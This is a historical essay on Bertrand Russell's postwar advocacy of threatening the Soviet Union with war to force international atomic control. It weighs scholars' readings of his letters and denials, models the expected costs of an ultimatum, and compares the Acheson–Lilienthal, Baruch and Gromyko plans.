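By the spring of 1947 Russell had become less hopeful about persuasion. On 30 April he told the Lords that inspection was the one thing the Russians could not stand. Gromyko had offered to open atomic factories to inspectors, but Russell thought Moscow could escape inspection by relabelling the building. If persuasion failed, he wanted the willing nations to form a tight alliance, share the advantages the United States then enjoyed, and try to frighten Russia into joining. Hansard (1947) records him asking "what degree of coercion it would be right and proper to apply", a question he left open.

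He spoke in the Netherlands and Belgium that autumn. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes* (1947) reported his warning that another war would leave little of Western Europe except a site for military outposts. This prospect made a threat more urgent, since war might come anyway, but also more dangerous, because Western Europe would suffer if the threat failed.

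Russell told the Royal Empire Society in London on 3 December 1947 that the alliance should tell Russia it could join on the agreed terms, and that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon, and emerge with a single government.

The writer and former diplomat Harold Nicolson was in the audience. In his *Spectator* column, *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1947) reported that the proposal shocked some of the liberals present. Russell had first ruled out compulsion as a route to world government because it would mean a third world war. He recommended a federation of right-minded nations instead, but this federation would then compel everyone else to join. Nicolson also asked who would decide which nations were good, since no court could settle the matter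 to everyone's satisfaction.

Nicolson had once believed something similar himself. Fifteen years earlier he had written a novel in which a peaceful power with a monopoly of atomic bombs imposed peace on the world. He now saw two mistakes in this idea. First, fear, as well as greed, causes wars, and the bomb would make frightened governments more frightened. Second, a peaceful power would have scruples about using the bomb, and everyone would know it. Russell had no good reply to the second objection, since Stalin had less reason to believe a threat from a government with such scruples.

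### Einstein's alternative

Albert Einstein wanted world government as much as Russell did, and in 1947 he tried to enlist Russell in a campaign for it. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which was raising a million dollars to educate the public about atomic weapons. On 19 November he offered to have the Committee reprint one of Russell's articles as a pamphlet if Russell would change some passages.

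In the article, Russell called for an American-led "Grand Alliance" that would press Russia to accept international control. He had also inferred from the Soviet refusal that Moscow expected to be able to win an atomic war within a few years. Einstein feared that publishing this claim would encourage talk of preventive war, which he said already preoccupied many Americans. He did not want to promote American leadership because he thought too many Americans already felt superior. He suggested appealing to self-interest instead of applying pressure, and thought the Russians had understandable reasons for disliking the American plan.

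Russell replied five days later and turned down the changes. He wrote that peace had only a slender chance, which depended on "frightening Russia". He denied having claimed that Russia was preparing an aggressive war. He thought it more likely that the Russians expected to fight a defensive one, but wrote that "the line of action is the same in either case".

That last point was probably his worst mistake in the exchange. A threat may stop an aggressor who is counting on weakness, but it may also convince a frightened government that it needs atomic bombs as quickly as possible. Whether a policy of threats would work therefore depended largely on whether the Soviet government was aggressive or frightened.

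Einstein had proposed that month in the *Atlantic Monthly* that the Western countries invite the Soviet Union to join a world government. If it refused, they should found one without it, while still aiming to bring it in later. The peer who spoke after Russell in the Lords that April had suggested much the same for atomic energy. He wanted the willing nations to set up the Atomic Development Authority, the international body in the American plan, and let the others join later on equal terms. Russell's alliance was also open to everyone, but it would go to war with a great power that stayed out.

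Blitz doubts that Einstein's plan would have persuaded anyone to give up much sovereignty, because states had created the League of Nations and the United Nations only after terrible wars, and the plan put off dealing with the main obstacle. In a later article, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz faults Russell for never debating the strategists of his time. For example, Russell apparently never responded to George Kennan, who warned in print in 1947 that threats could leave the Soviet leaders unable to back down without losing prestige, even when they had good reason to back down.

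Einstein's plan would not have started a war, which is a major advantage. But it would have done nothing to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb outside the new organisation, and Moscow would probably have seen a world government that had a central army but no Soviet member as a hostile alliance.

### The letter to Marseille and the Westminster School talk

In a speech published in January 1948, Russell still called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would yield. By 6 March, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he was recommending the threat but offering no opinion on whether it would work.

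In April he tried to list every way the conflict could end. Of the outcomes he thought at all realistic, he most wanted an agreement to divide the world, with each side leaving the other's part alone. His second choice was an early war that the United States won, his third was a Soviet victory, and his last was a draw, since that might lead to another war. He expected war. His first choice did not include a world government, although he had told readers a year earlier that only a world government could prevent great wars.

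On 5 May 1948 Russell wrote a letter that caused him trouble for the rest of his life. Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. In his reply (Russell 1948, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*), Russell agreed with all of Marseille's assumptions. He said that as soon as Russia rejected the American plan, he had urged an alliance and a threat of war. He thought Marseille's proposal amounted to the same thing, because inspecting a country by force was legally an act of war.

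Professional strategists had since persuaded him, at least partly, that it would be better to wait. They told him that the West would be stronger in a few years and that Russia would still have no atomic bombs. For the moment, nothing could prevent the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the English Channel. Russell described what he thought would follow. The occupiers would send practically all educated people to labour camps, where most would die, and the region would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He went on:

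> Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while.

Russell wrote that communism had to be wiped out and world government established. He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

Russell was more cautious in public for the rest of the year. In a Swedish newspaper in June he doubted that Moscow would accept inspection, but did not call for an ultimatum. In September he wrote that world government would probably come only through force, but that everyone should keep trying to avoid war.

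In a talk to pupils at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948, Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians could see that they would lose a war. He also said that the alliance must "impose itself upon the whole world", though he went on to discuss re-educating the Russians over thirty years, which suggests he was not thinking only of conquest.

When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell said there were three alternatives if Russia's aggressive policy continued. The first was war before Russia had atomic bombs, which would end fairly quickly in a Western victory. The second was war after Russia had them, which the West would also win, but only after frightful destruction. The third was submission, which he dismissed as unthinkable. He said the choice between the two wars seemed clear to him.

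The next day the *Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered decades afterwards that Russell had called for an atomic attack on humanitarian grounds. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, answered that Lawson had forgotten the condition about Soviet policy, which Russell thought important enough to have the printer italicize. Lawson replied that Russell had expected that policy to continue.

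Both men had a point. Russell was answering a question about what would happen in a war, and he had just recommended a way to prevent one. But he had also said that an early war was clearly better than a late one and that submission was out of the question, so a listener could reasonably conclude that he wanted the early war unless Moscow changed course.

Russell returned to threats on 3 September 1949, when he wrote that the West should insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary". He did not know that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier.

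### Other ultimatums

William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an aircraft. In a *Saturday Evening Post* article in November 1948, he argued that the United States should demand that Moscow accept international control and, if it refused, bomb its atomic plants before they could produce a weapon. George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator, also argued for an ultimatum on atomic control in his book *If Russia Strikes* (1949). Neither man asked for world government, so their demands were smaller than Russell's in 1945, but they too wanted Moscow to open its most secret installations to foreigners.

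Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, favoured an ultimatum with different demands. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, reported to Washington that Churchill thought war would become certain once the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. Churchill wanted the West to tell the Soviets at once to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities". He believed they would yield. He was vaguer in public, telling the Commons that January that the best chance of avoiding war was to "bring matters to a head" with Moscow before it was too late.

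According to an FBI memorandum, the American senator Styles Bridges said that Churchill had privately urged him in 1947 to support an atomic attack on Russia, apparently without an ultimatum. This secondhand account is much weaker evidence than the ambassador's dispatch.

Churchill's terms, as Douglas reported them, dealt with territory. A Soviet government that accepted them could have gone on building its bomb, which Churchill thought would make war certain. He would have needed a further demand to remove that danger.

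### What a threat costs

The earlier comparison between attacking and waiting extends easily to an ultimatum. As before, L1 is the loss from a war now, L2 the loss from a later war, p the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and r the chance of it after an attack. Let q be the chance that Moscow yields. Let s be the chance of a later war even after it yields, because it might cheat and build bombs in secret. The expected loss from making the threat, and carrying it out if Moscow refuses, is

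q·s·L2 + (1−q)(L1 + r·L2).

The threat costs fewer lives than waiting, on average, if this is less than p·L2.

This example uses the same invented numbers as before: 10 million deaths in a war now, 100 million in a later one, and r at 0.1. It also sets s at 0.05 and assumes that Moscow is as likely to yield as to refuse. The expected loss from a threat is then 2.5 million deaths from cheating plus 10 million from the war that follows a refusal, or 12.5 million in total. The threat is therefore better than waiting if p is more than 0.125, while an attack without warning is better than waiting only if p is more than 0.2.

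An ultimatum therefore seems better than an attack if the warning does no harm. But the Soviet army could use the time to advance into Western Europe, and factories and officials could move out of the cities. In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Lackey (1984) suspects that merely delivering the ultimatum might have led to a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. The last column of the table covers the case where the warning raises the deaths in a war now from 10 million to 30 million.

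| Chance that Moscow yields (q) | Threaten only if p is more than | The same, if the warning makes the war deadlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.365 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If we assume the deadlier war, an ultimatum is better than a surprise attack only if Moscow is more than about 57 per cent likely to yield. Someone who expected a refusal and cared only about these totals would do better to attack without warning or to wait. In May 1948 Russell expected a refusal and thought a war at that time would devastate Western Europe, so he had good reason to tell Marseille that waiting would be valuable.

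Tougher inspection terms lower s, because cheating is harder, but they probably also lower q, because Moscow has more to lose by agreeing. Churchill's territorial terms might have been easier to accept than inspection, but they would have left the Soviet bomb programme untouched, so s might have been almost as large as p.

A threat also commits the government that makes it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a later war and a 50 percent chance that Moscow would yield to a threat. Ignoring any added deaths from giving Moscow warning, the official expects 12.5 million deaths from threatening and 15 million from waiting, and so recommends the threat. If Moscow refuses, the expected toll is 20 million deaths from going to war and still 15 million from backing down, so by this reckoning the official would be wrong to carry out the threat, even though making it was right.

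One alternative is to bluff. If Stalin believed the bluff half the time, and the United States could back down without harm when he didn't, bluffing would lead to only 10 million deaths on average. But if he saw through it, every later American promise to defend Europe would be less credible. Russell said he had not been bluffing. "You can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called," he told the BBC in 1959.

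Blitz defends Russell with the philosopher R. M. Hare's argument that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. But if the threat fails, someone still has to order the bombing, and by then the threat can no longer do the good it might have done.

### Did Russell advocate preventive war?

Scholars have argued about this for decades, with less disagreement over what Russell wrote than over what to call it.

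Perkins distinguishes three positions: wanting war without conditions, wanting to threaten war and fight if the threat fails while expecting it to succeed, and wanting the same threat while expecting it to fail. He thinks Russell publicly held the second, optimistic position from 1945 to 1947 and never called for war without conditions. He finds the third, pessimistic position only once, in the letter to Marseille. Perkins considers the difference between the second and third positions a moral one, because someone who expects a threat to work does not expect the policy to cause a war.

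Lackey thinks the ultimatum makes little difference. He describes the *Cavalcade* article as "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". He argues that Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty, and that when a demand is that extreme, the distinction between conditional and unconditional war "virtually dissolves". Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and that it could have kept its socialist system. This is true, though a government as secretive as Stalin's might have found inspection alone intolerable. In a later reply, Lackey added that even an apparently unconditional call for war has conditions in the speaker's intentions.

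Blitz says that Russell threatened war but did not advocate preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty at the end of a trial because he wants an execution. Blitz does not think the justification for the threat depends on how likely Moscow was to comply.

Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, answered that Blitz had made the policy sound too harmless. Blitz described the policy as threatening war if Russia rejected international control, which made a threat sound like the worst that could happen. Russell meant that the West should go to war if Russia still refused.

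The arithmetic supports Perkins. When q, the probability of compliance, is 0.9, the threat is far better than an attack, and when q is close to zero the two are almost the same. Lackey is therefore wrong about threats that will probably work, though nearly right about those that are sure to fail. The kind of policy Russell was recommending depends largely on the likelihood of compliance, which Blitz plays down.

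The letter to Marseille is the hardest document for Blitz to explain. He treats it as a private expression of feeling and connects its tone to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But the full blockade began in late June, seven weeks after the letter. The Soviets had been interfering with traffic since the spring, but Russell did not mention Berlin. He was also restating his public policy, this time predicting that it would fail. The police officer in Blitz's comparison expects to get the confession he wants, whereas Russell expected a refusal and thought the war would be worth it.

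Lackey's reading fits the letter better, since a threat that Russell expected to fail was close to a plan for war. But Russell blamed the likely refusal on the Soviet leaders' ignorance, not on the harshness of his terms. The letter also cannot show what he expected in 1945, when he told readers that Moscow might hesitate and then agree.

The letter best fits Perkins's category of a threat expected to fail, although that category leaves out Russell's advice to wait. Russell did not ask for an ultimatum that month. He wrote that if delay could save Western Europe, it would be "an immeasurable boon".

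Perkins's timeline may also be too neat. In November 1947 Russell told Einstein that frightening Russia offered only a slender hope of peace, but nine days later he told the Royal Empire Society that Russia would probably give way. He may have changed his mind, or he may have sounded more confident in front of an audience than he felt.

Perkins says he does not mind whether people call Russell's policy preventive war, as long as they understand the policy. It was preventive war as this report uses the term, because no Soviet attack was imminent, though it had a condition attached.

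### Denials and admissions

Russell's later accounts made the argument much harder to settle. Eight days after the Westminster School talk, the *Observer* printed a letter in which he denied urging immediate war with Russia. He said, accurately, that he had told the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to Moscow. In his 1950 Nobel Prize lecture, he felt secure enough to joke about the subject. He proposed pools of mechanical sharks to satisfy people's craving for excitement, and said that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with them.

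In 1951 Russell wrote to the *New Statesman*, which had claimed that he once wanted to start dropping bombs on Moscow. He denied the claim but admitted that, at the time of the American plan, he had thought threats might induce the Russians to accept it. In 1953 he told the *Nation* that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention", and referred readers to his earlier letter. Perkins and Blitz both defend these denials, because Russell was denying that he had wanted an unprovoked attack and had already admitted to the threats.

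Marseille then published the 1948 letter in the *Saturday Review* in October 1954, and Russell changed his story. In the same issue, Russell explained that he had thought the Russians might give in to a threat, but he did not mention that he had predicted the opposite. In 1959 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. He said it was "entirely true", that he did not repent of it, and that the odds had been in favour of a Russian surrender. When a reader pointed out that he had told the *Nation* something else, Russell said he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats.

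In his autobiography, published in 1969, Russell wrote that he had recommended an ultimatum casually in 1948, in a private letter and in a speech that he did not expect the press to examine. He left out three years of articles and lectures on the subject. He still defended the policy, saying he had thought Russia very likely to yield.

Russell's biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk suspect a cover-up. Blitz thinks that years of hostile questions wore Russell down until he accepted his critics' confused version of events. Perkins believes that Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille but not the policy, since in his 1953 denial he referred readers to a letter in which he had admitted the policy. When the letter to Marseille appeared, Russell was becoming a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Perkins suggests that he admitted to something less serious, making a threat that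 he expected to work, and blamed his memory for the rest.

Nobody can prove Russell's motive, but Perkins's explanation fits the pattern of his errors better than the others do. Russell got dates and places wrong in various ways, but his errors about whether he had expected Moscow to yield always made the letter look better.

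## The Baruch Plan and the charge that it was imposed

Russell and the others who favoured an ultimatum wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet government accept a treaty it had some good reasons to dislike. American officials wrote the treaty proposal in two steps. In March 1946 a group of consultants designed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of atomic energy. In June Bernard Baruch presented the design to the UN Atomic Energy Commission after adding punishments for violations and removing the veto. The Soviet government said the United States was trying to keep its monopoly, and several Western critics thought the terms unfair. Some of the terms they disliked most were already in the March version.

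### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to chair a committee on atomic control. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on it. The committee gave the detailed work to a five-member panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the five agreed on a plan, which they set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The report soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

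They had begun with the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise, but all five came to think it would fail. Most of the steps in producing electricity from uranium are also steps in making a bomb. In either case, a country mines and refines uranium. It may then enrich it, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily, or put it in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. Either product can go into a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who finds a lawful plant still has to work out what its owner intends.

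Inspection would also be an enormous job. By one estimate, a single diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, question officials of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anybody. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for bad faith, and without them the agency would miss factories that used new methods, because its inspectors would not know what to look for.

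The best argument in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was that inspectors could not remove the fear of cheating while every country owned plants that it could convert to making bombs. A government that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme as insurance, and so would the neighbours.

Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), reports that Conant and Groves thought the consultants were too critical of inspection. Lilienthal changed some passages, but the tone stayed negative. The consultants may have been too pessimistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that remain in national hands. But the agency has been helped by satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling, which nobody could count on in 1946, when Stalin's government barely let foreigners travel. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026)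 credits these tools with making it possible to watch atomic work from outside a country.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would still have to find the mine, but they would no longer have to judge anyone's motives.

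This body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material if there is some uranium to start with. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because the consultants thought that people who had to recognise a secret bomb programme needed to know the latest ways of making bombs.

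Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, build small research reactors, and generate electricity in reactors that ran on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants, because the dangerous reactors that made fuel for the safe ones would generate about as much power as the safe ones did. An international agency would therefore own large power stations inside national economies. The consultants admitted they had not worked out how it would sell the electricity.

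The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep what the consultants called a strategic balance. If the system collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil, so none would start an arms race far ahead of the others. A seizure would also serve as a warning, since the consultants thought a country would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

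Wu describes how one of the consultants imagined a violation and the response to it. The ruler of an invented country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to seize an atomic plant and expel the Authority's staff. When the other members get no satisfactory explanation, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. The consultants were therefore relying on war to enforce the plan, much as Baruch did, but they left this out of the report because they thought it was for politicians to say.

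The safe power reactors depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with something that spoiled it for bombs but not for power. Removing the additive would take a complex plant, and the consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. They warned that new techniques might change this. Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated denaturing, and Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. Wu's judgment is a little harsh on uranium denaturing, since uranium-235 diluted with ordinary uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. But the hope was mistaken for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a test device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which is close to what the consultants considered a safe fuel.

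The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also wrongly assumed that rich uranium ore was rare enough for one agency to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found it in many more places, which made a monopoly of the mines impractical. The report also predicted, six years before the first hydrogen bomb, that nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. This mistake would have mattered less, because control of uranium would also have covered the atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

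### What Baruch changed

Truman picked Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, partly because Congress trusted him not to give away secrets. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His team was mostly bankers, plus a mining engineer, and they thought the consultants' plan would warn of violations but had no means of punishing them. Baruch still accepted most of the plan, and his main changes concerned punishment, the veto and the mines.

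Baruch first wanted the treaty to list offences and set punishments for them. Everyone from the Acheson and Lilienthal groups who met him opposed this, apparently because they thought no such scheme would work between the great powers. Lilienthal agreed that the plan was only a warning device but said absolute security was impossible. Baruch replied that the public should know how little protection a warning gave, and he won over Truman.

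In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch argued that simply renouncing weapons had failed before, and that a country with a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving the weapon up. He therefore wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for having a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running dangerous projects without a licence. The penalties could be as serious as the member countries wished. He also suggested trying individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

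The second change was to remove the veto for atomic violations and keep it for everything else. With the veto, a permanent member could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch's main argument was that there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He had a stronger argument than the one he stressed, since a veto can block punishment forever, even when there is plenty of time.

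The Americans had wanted the veto themselves when they negotiated the Charter in 1945, because the administration would not let other countries order American forces into a war it could not foresee. Baruch's proposal raised the same problem, but the American government could accept it more easily in 1946, when it expected the Soviet Union to be the violator and expected to win the votes.

The change in favour of private industry mostly concerned mines. Mining executives told Baruch that an international agency would upset wages and be very hard to manage. John Hancock, a banker on his team, added that some countries depended on mines where uranium was only a by-product. Baruch dropped the demand that the Authority own every mine and proposed that it have "dominion" over the ore, with arrangements to suit each deposit. The Authority would still own all uranium and thorium once miners had produced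 them. Elsewhere, Baruch was less generous to national and private projects than the consultants had been. They had hoped for lively competition in the safe fields, while he mainly wanted to license and inspect the work there.

Critics also blamed Baruch for starting with a survey of uranium, which would expose Soviet resources at once. He reasoned that nobody could plan fair production and distribution without knowing where the ore was. The consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and had wanted continuous surveys for it. The survey would cover every country, but the Soviet Union would lose more by it, because it kept its mines secret and the Americans had no other good way to learn about them.

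### Who would go first

The complaint about the survey was part of a larger dispute over stages, the order in which countries would make concessions. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they feared that a schedule would imply distrust of other countries and give the plan "a made-in-America stamp", in the words of a history that Wu quotes. Acheson's committee insisted that they include them. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its army home while the Soviet Union kept a large one, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the schedule to show Americans where they would stand if someone double-crossed them.

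The table simplifies the order in Acheson's covering letter to the report.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The science that other countries need to judge the plan | Nothing |
| The Authority takes over raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, and its uranium ore | Secrecy about its uranium, then the ore itself |
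| The Authority takes over production | Its plants and industrial know-how | Any plants it has built |
| The Authority takes over explosives | The design of the bomb | Any weapons research of its own |

Neither Acheson nor Baruch gave a date for stopping bomb production or disposing of the bombs. Acheson's letter said only that it would have to happen at some stage. Baruch said it would happen once the system was working and the punishments were in place.

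The raw materials step was the most dangerous for Moscow. A country without uranium cannot make a bomb, so a Soviet government that kept to the agreement would have had to stop its programme at that point. The United States would still have had its bombs, its plants and the material it had already refined. The consultants presented this as an advantage, assuring American readers that if the system broke down during the transition, all the working plants would be in the United States. The balance meant to protect everyone would exist only after the Authority had built plants elsewhere.

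Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made this objection in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, factories making more, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Russians to show both their cards at once, before it decided whether to go on with the game. Wallace thought that if the positions were reversed, Americans would make a counterproposal for the record and concentrate on building a bomb.

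The letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed Wallace that month. *The Role of America in the World Today* (Silver, 1946), a sermon by an American rabbi, attributes Wallace's departure to the letter and to a speech he had made in New York.

Baruch answered that Wallace had misread the plan, because the treaty would fix the stages and Washington could not stop whenever it liked. The text partly supports him. In his speech, he had said that the Authority's charter should either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next. The Commission later proposed that the Commission itself should supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. Wallace was therefore wrong to suggest that the United States alone would decide, though he was right that nobody had offered Moscow a date. Congress had also just made it illegal to share industrial atomic information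 with other countries until both houses declared that effective safeguards existed. A treaty could override that law, but the Soviets had some reason to wonder how much an American negotiator could promise.

The Americans had a better reply on the substance, which was that only they had anything to dismantle. In October Baruch asked why the United States alone should disarm as a gesture of good will. Truman had put it more bluntly in July, writing to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. If the United States gave up its bombs early and another country cheated, that country would have a monopoly.

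### Gromyko's plan

Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would first sign an agreement banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy the ones they had within three months. Each would pass its own laws to punish violators. One committee would look at sharing scientific information and another at ways to ensure that countries kept the agreement.

Gromyko's proposed ban on atomic weapons was simple and would have removed the danger that the Soviet Union cared about most. It had a precedent of sorts in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and was largely respected by the main powers in the Second World War. But the protocol let countries keep their gas, so a government that used it could expect retaliation in kind. Under Gromyko's ban nobody would openly have any bombs, so a country that secretly kept one would have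 no such retaliation to fear.

The worst fault of the Soviet proposal was that it would have banned the bomb before any checks were agreed. Soviet delegates themselves recognised that a second agreement, on control, was not guaranteed. The United States would have given up its bombs within three months in return for a possible control system that the Soviet Union had not yet described. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and it could have gone on mining uranium and building reactors, either in secret or openly for supposedly peaceful purposes.

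Destroying the bombs would not have settled much, because taking a bomb apart leaves the uranium or plutonium, which is by far the hardest part to make. When the Commission discussed this in 1947, the American delegate said that the real problem was who controlled the material. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the material, but would not discuss control of it separately from destruction of the weapons. The delegates also could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

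Soviet proposals became more detailed in 1947. Moscow accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country and proposed almost no means of finding hidden plants. American officials complained that the inspectors would mainly check bookkeeping and reports. The complaint seems fair, because inspectors who see only declared plants may catch a country diverting material from one of them but not building another in secret.

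So Gromyko's plan was at least as lopsided as Baruch's. Only the United States had the bomb, so one side had to take a risk first, and each government proposed that the other do so. They could have tried to narrow the gap, for example by trading a halt in American bomb production on a fixed date for early access to Soviet mines. The Department of Energy found that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. But Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, concluded in October that stopping production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. A Soviet diplomat had just told him privately that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control.

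### Who would control the Authority

The Authority would have an international staff, but the countries that supervised it would mostly be friends of the United States. Moscow could see this in the first week. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, relayed a Soviet news agency report that Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had endorsed Baruch's proposals by 19 June, five days after he announced them. Few governments can have studied such a large transfer of power very closely in that time.

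That autumn Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his government that an international authority would in practice be American, and that it would take over Soviet resources and stop independent Soviet work. He advised rejecting the proposal and continuing the Soviet programme. He was writing for officials who were already spending heavily on a bomb and would have welcomed this advice, but it followed reasonably well from the text. Under either American plan, the Soviet Union could not legally open a uranium mine without outside permission.

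Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made the public case against the plan to the UN General Assembly on 29 October. He said Baruch's plan came from a desire to preserve the American monopoly. He also warned that a country relying on atomic bombs might one day face atomic bombs and something else from the other side.

Molotov was wrong about the plan's final result. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in its section on the transition, told Americans that control would speed up the loss of their monopoly, since the Authority would eventually need American knowledge and some American plants. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would have done better to share nothing. But Molotov had a point about the transition, when the United States would keep its monopoly with United Nations approval, after the Soviet Union had promised not to challenge it.

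The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1948, discussed Soviet interests in his book of that year, *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*. He thought atomic power would matter more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which already had plenty of cheap energy. He argued that an authority with a Western majority could hold back Soviet industry by deciding where to build power stations. In his view, the principle of strategic balance made this worse because it distributed the stations by military risk rather than need.

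Blackett's objection to the survey was stronger. The Soviet Union's best protection against American bombers was its size and the difficulty of finding its factories. Inspectors would map those factories while the Americans still had the bombs. Blackett also thought that the bombs of the 1940s were too few and too weak to defeat a country that large, so Moscow did not need to accept poor terms out of fear. His point about electricity looks weaker in hindsight, because atomic power supplied very little of anyone's energy for the next twenty years. But nobody knew that in 1948, and the consultants had encouraged high hopes for it.

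The Commission tried to meet some of these fears in 1947. Its second report proposed that the treaty, not the Authority, should set the rules for spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. The Authority would own its property in trust for all the members, and inspectors would need warrants or special consent for some searches. These terms would have limited what a hostile majority could do, but the Soviet government still rejected international ownership. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs.

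Baruch answered objections about sovereignty by saying that every treaty limits it, and that countries sign treaties because they expect to gain. That argument applies to a country that is free to refuse, but it does not show that the bargain is a good one. At one meeting McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, had suggested that the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea, but Stalin could have seen for himself that thousands of foreigners with a right of access might have that effect.

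### The veto and the threat of war

The loudest argument was about the veto, though it may have been the least useful. Gromyko said the great powers had founded the UN on unanimity and any exception would undermine it. The Americans replied that the exception covered only atomic matters and bound only countries that agreed to it. Both sides treated the question as a test of good faith.

Walter Lippmann, the leading American columnist on foreign affairs, thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. He argued that punishing a great power would mean fighting a major war, and that the other powers would decide whether to fight regardless of how the Security Council voted. Wallace also thought the veto irrelevant, because countries that had signed the treaty could act against a violator without the Council's permission.

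The Americans came close to making the same argument. In July their delegation pointed out that Article 51 of the UN Charter allowed a country to defend itself against armed attack, alone or with allies, and that no veto applied to this right. They suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. In 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests asked Congress for a similar redefinition, but Moscow would have agreed in advance to the one in the treaty. If the treaty defined seizing a plant as an armed attack, though, Baruch had little need to remove the veto as well.

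Lippmann's argument is right about war between great powers, but it leaves out some uses of a vote. A formal finding that a country had broken the treaty might have brought in hesitant allies or made milder penalties possible. Baruch gave up a lot for these modest benefits. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, who thought the veto issue let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the UN Charter instead of explaining why they would not accept inspectors.

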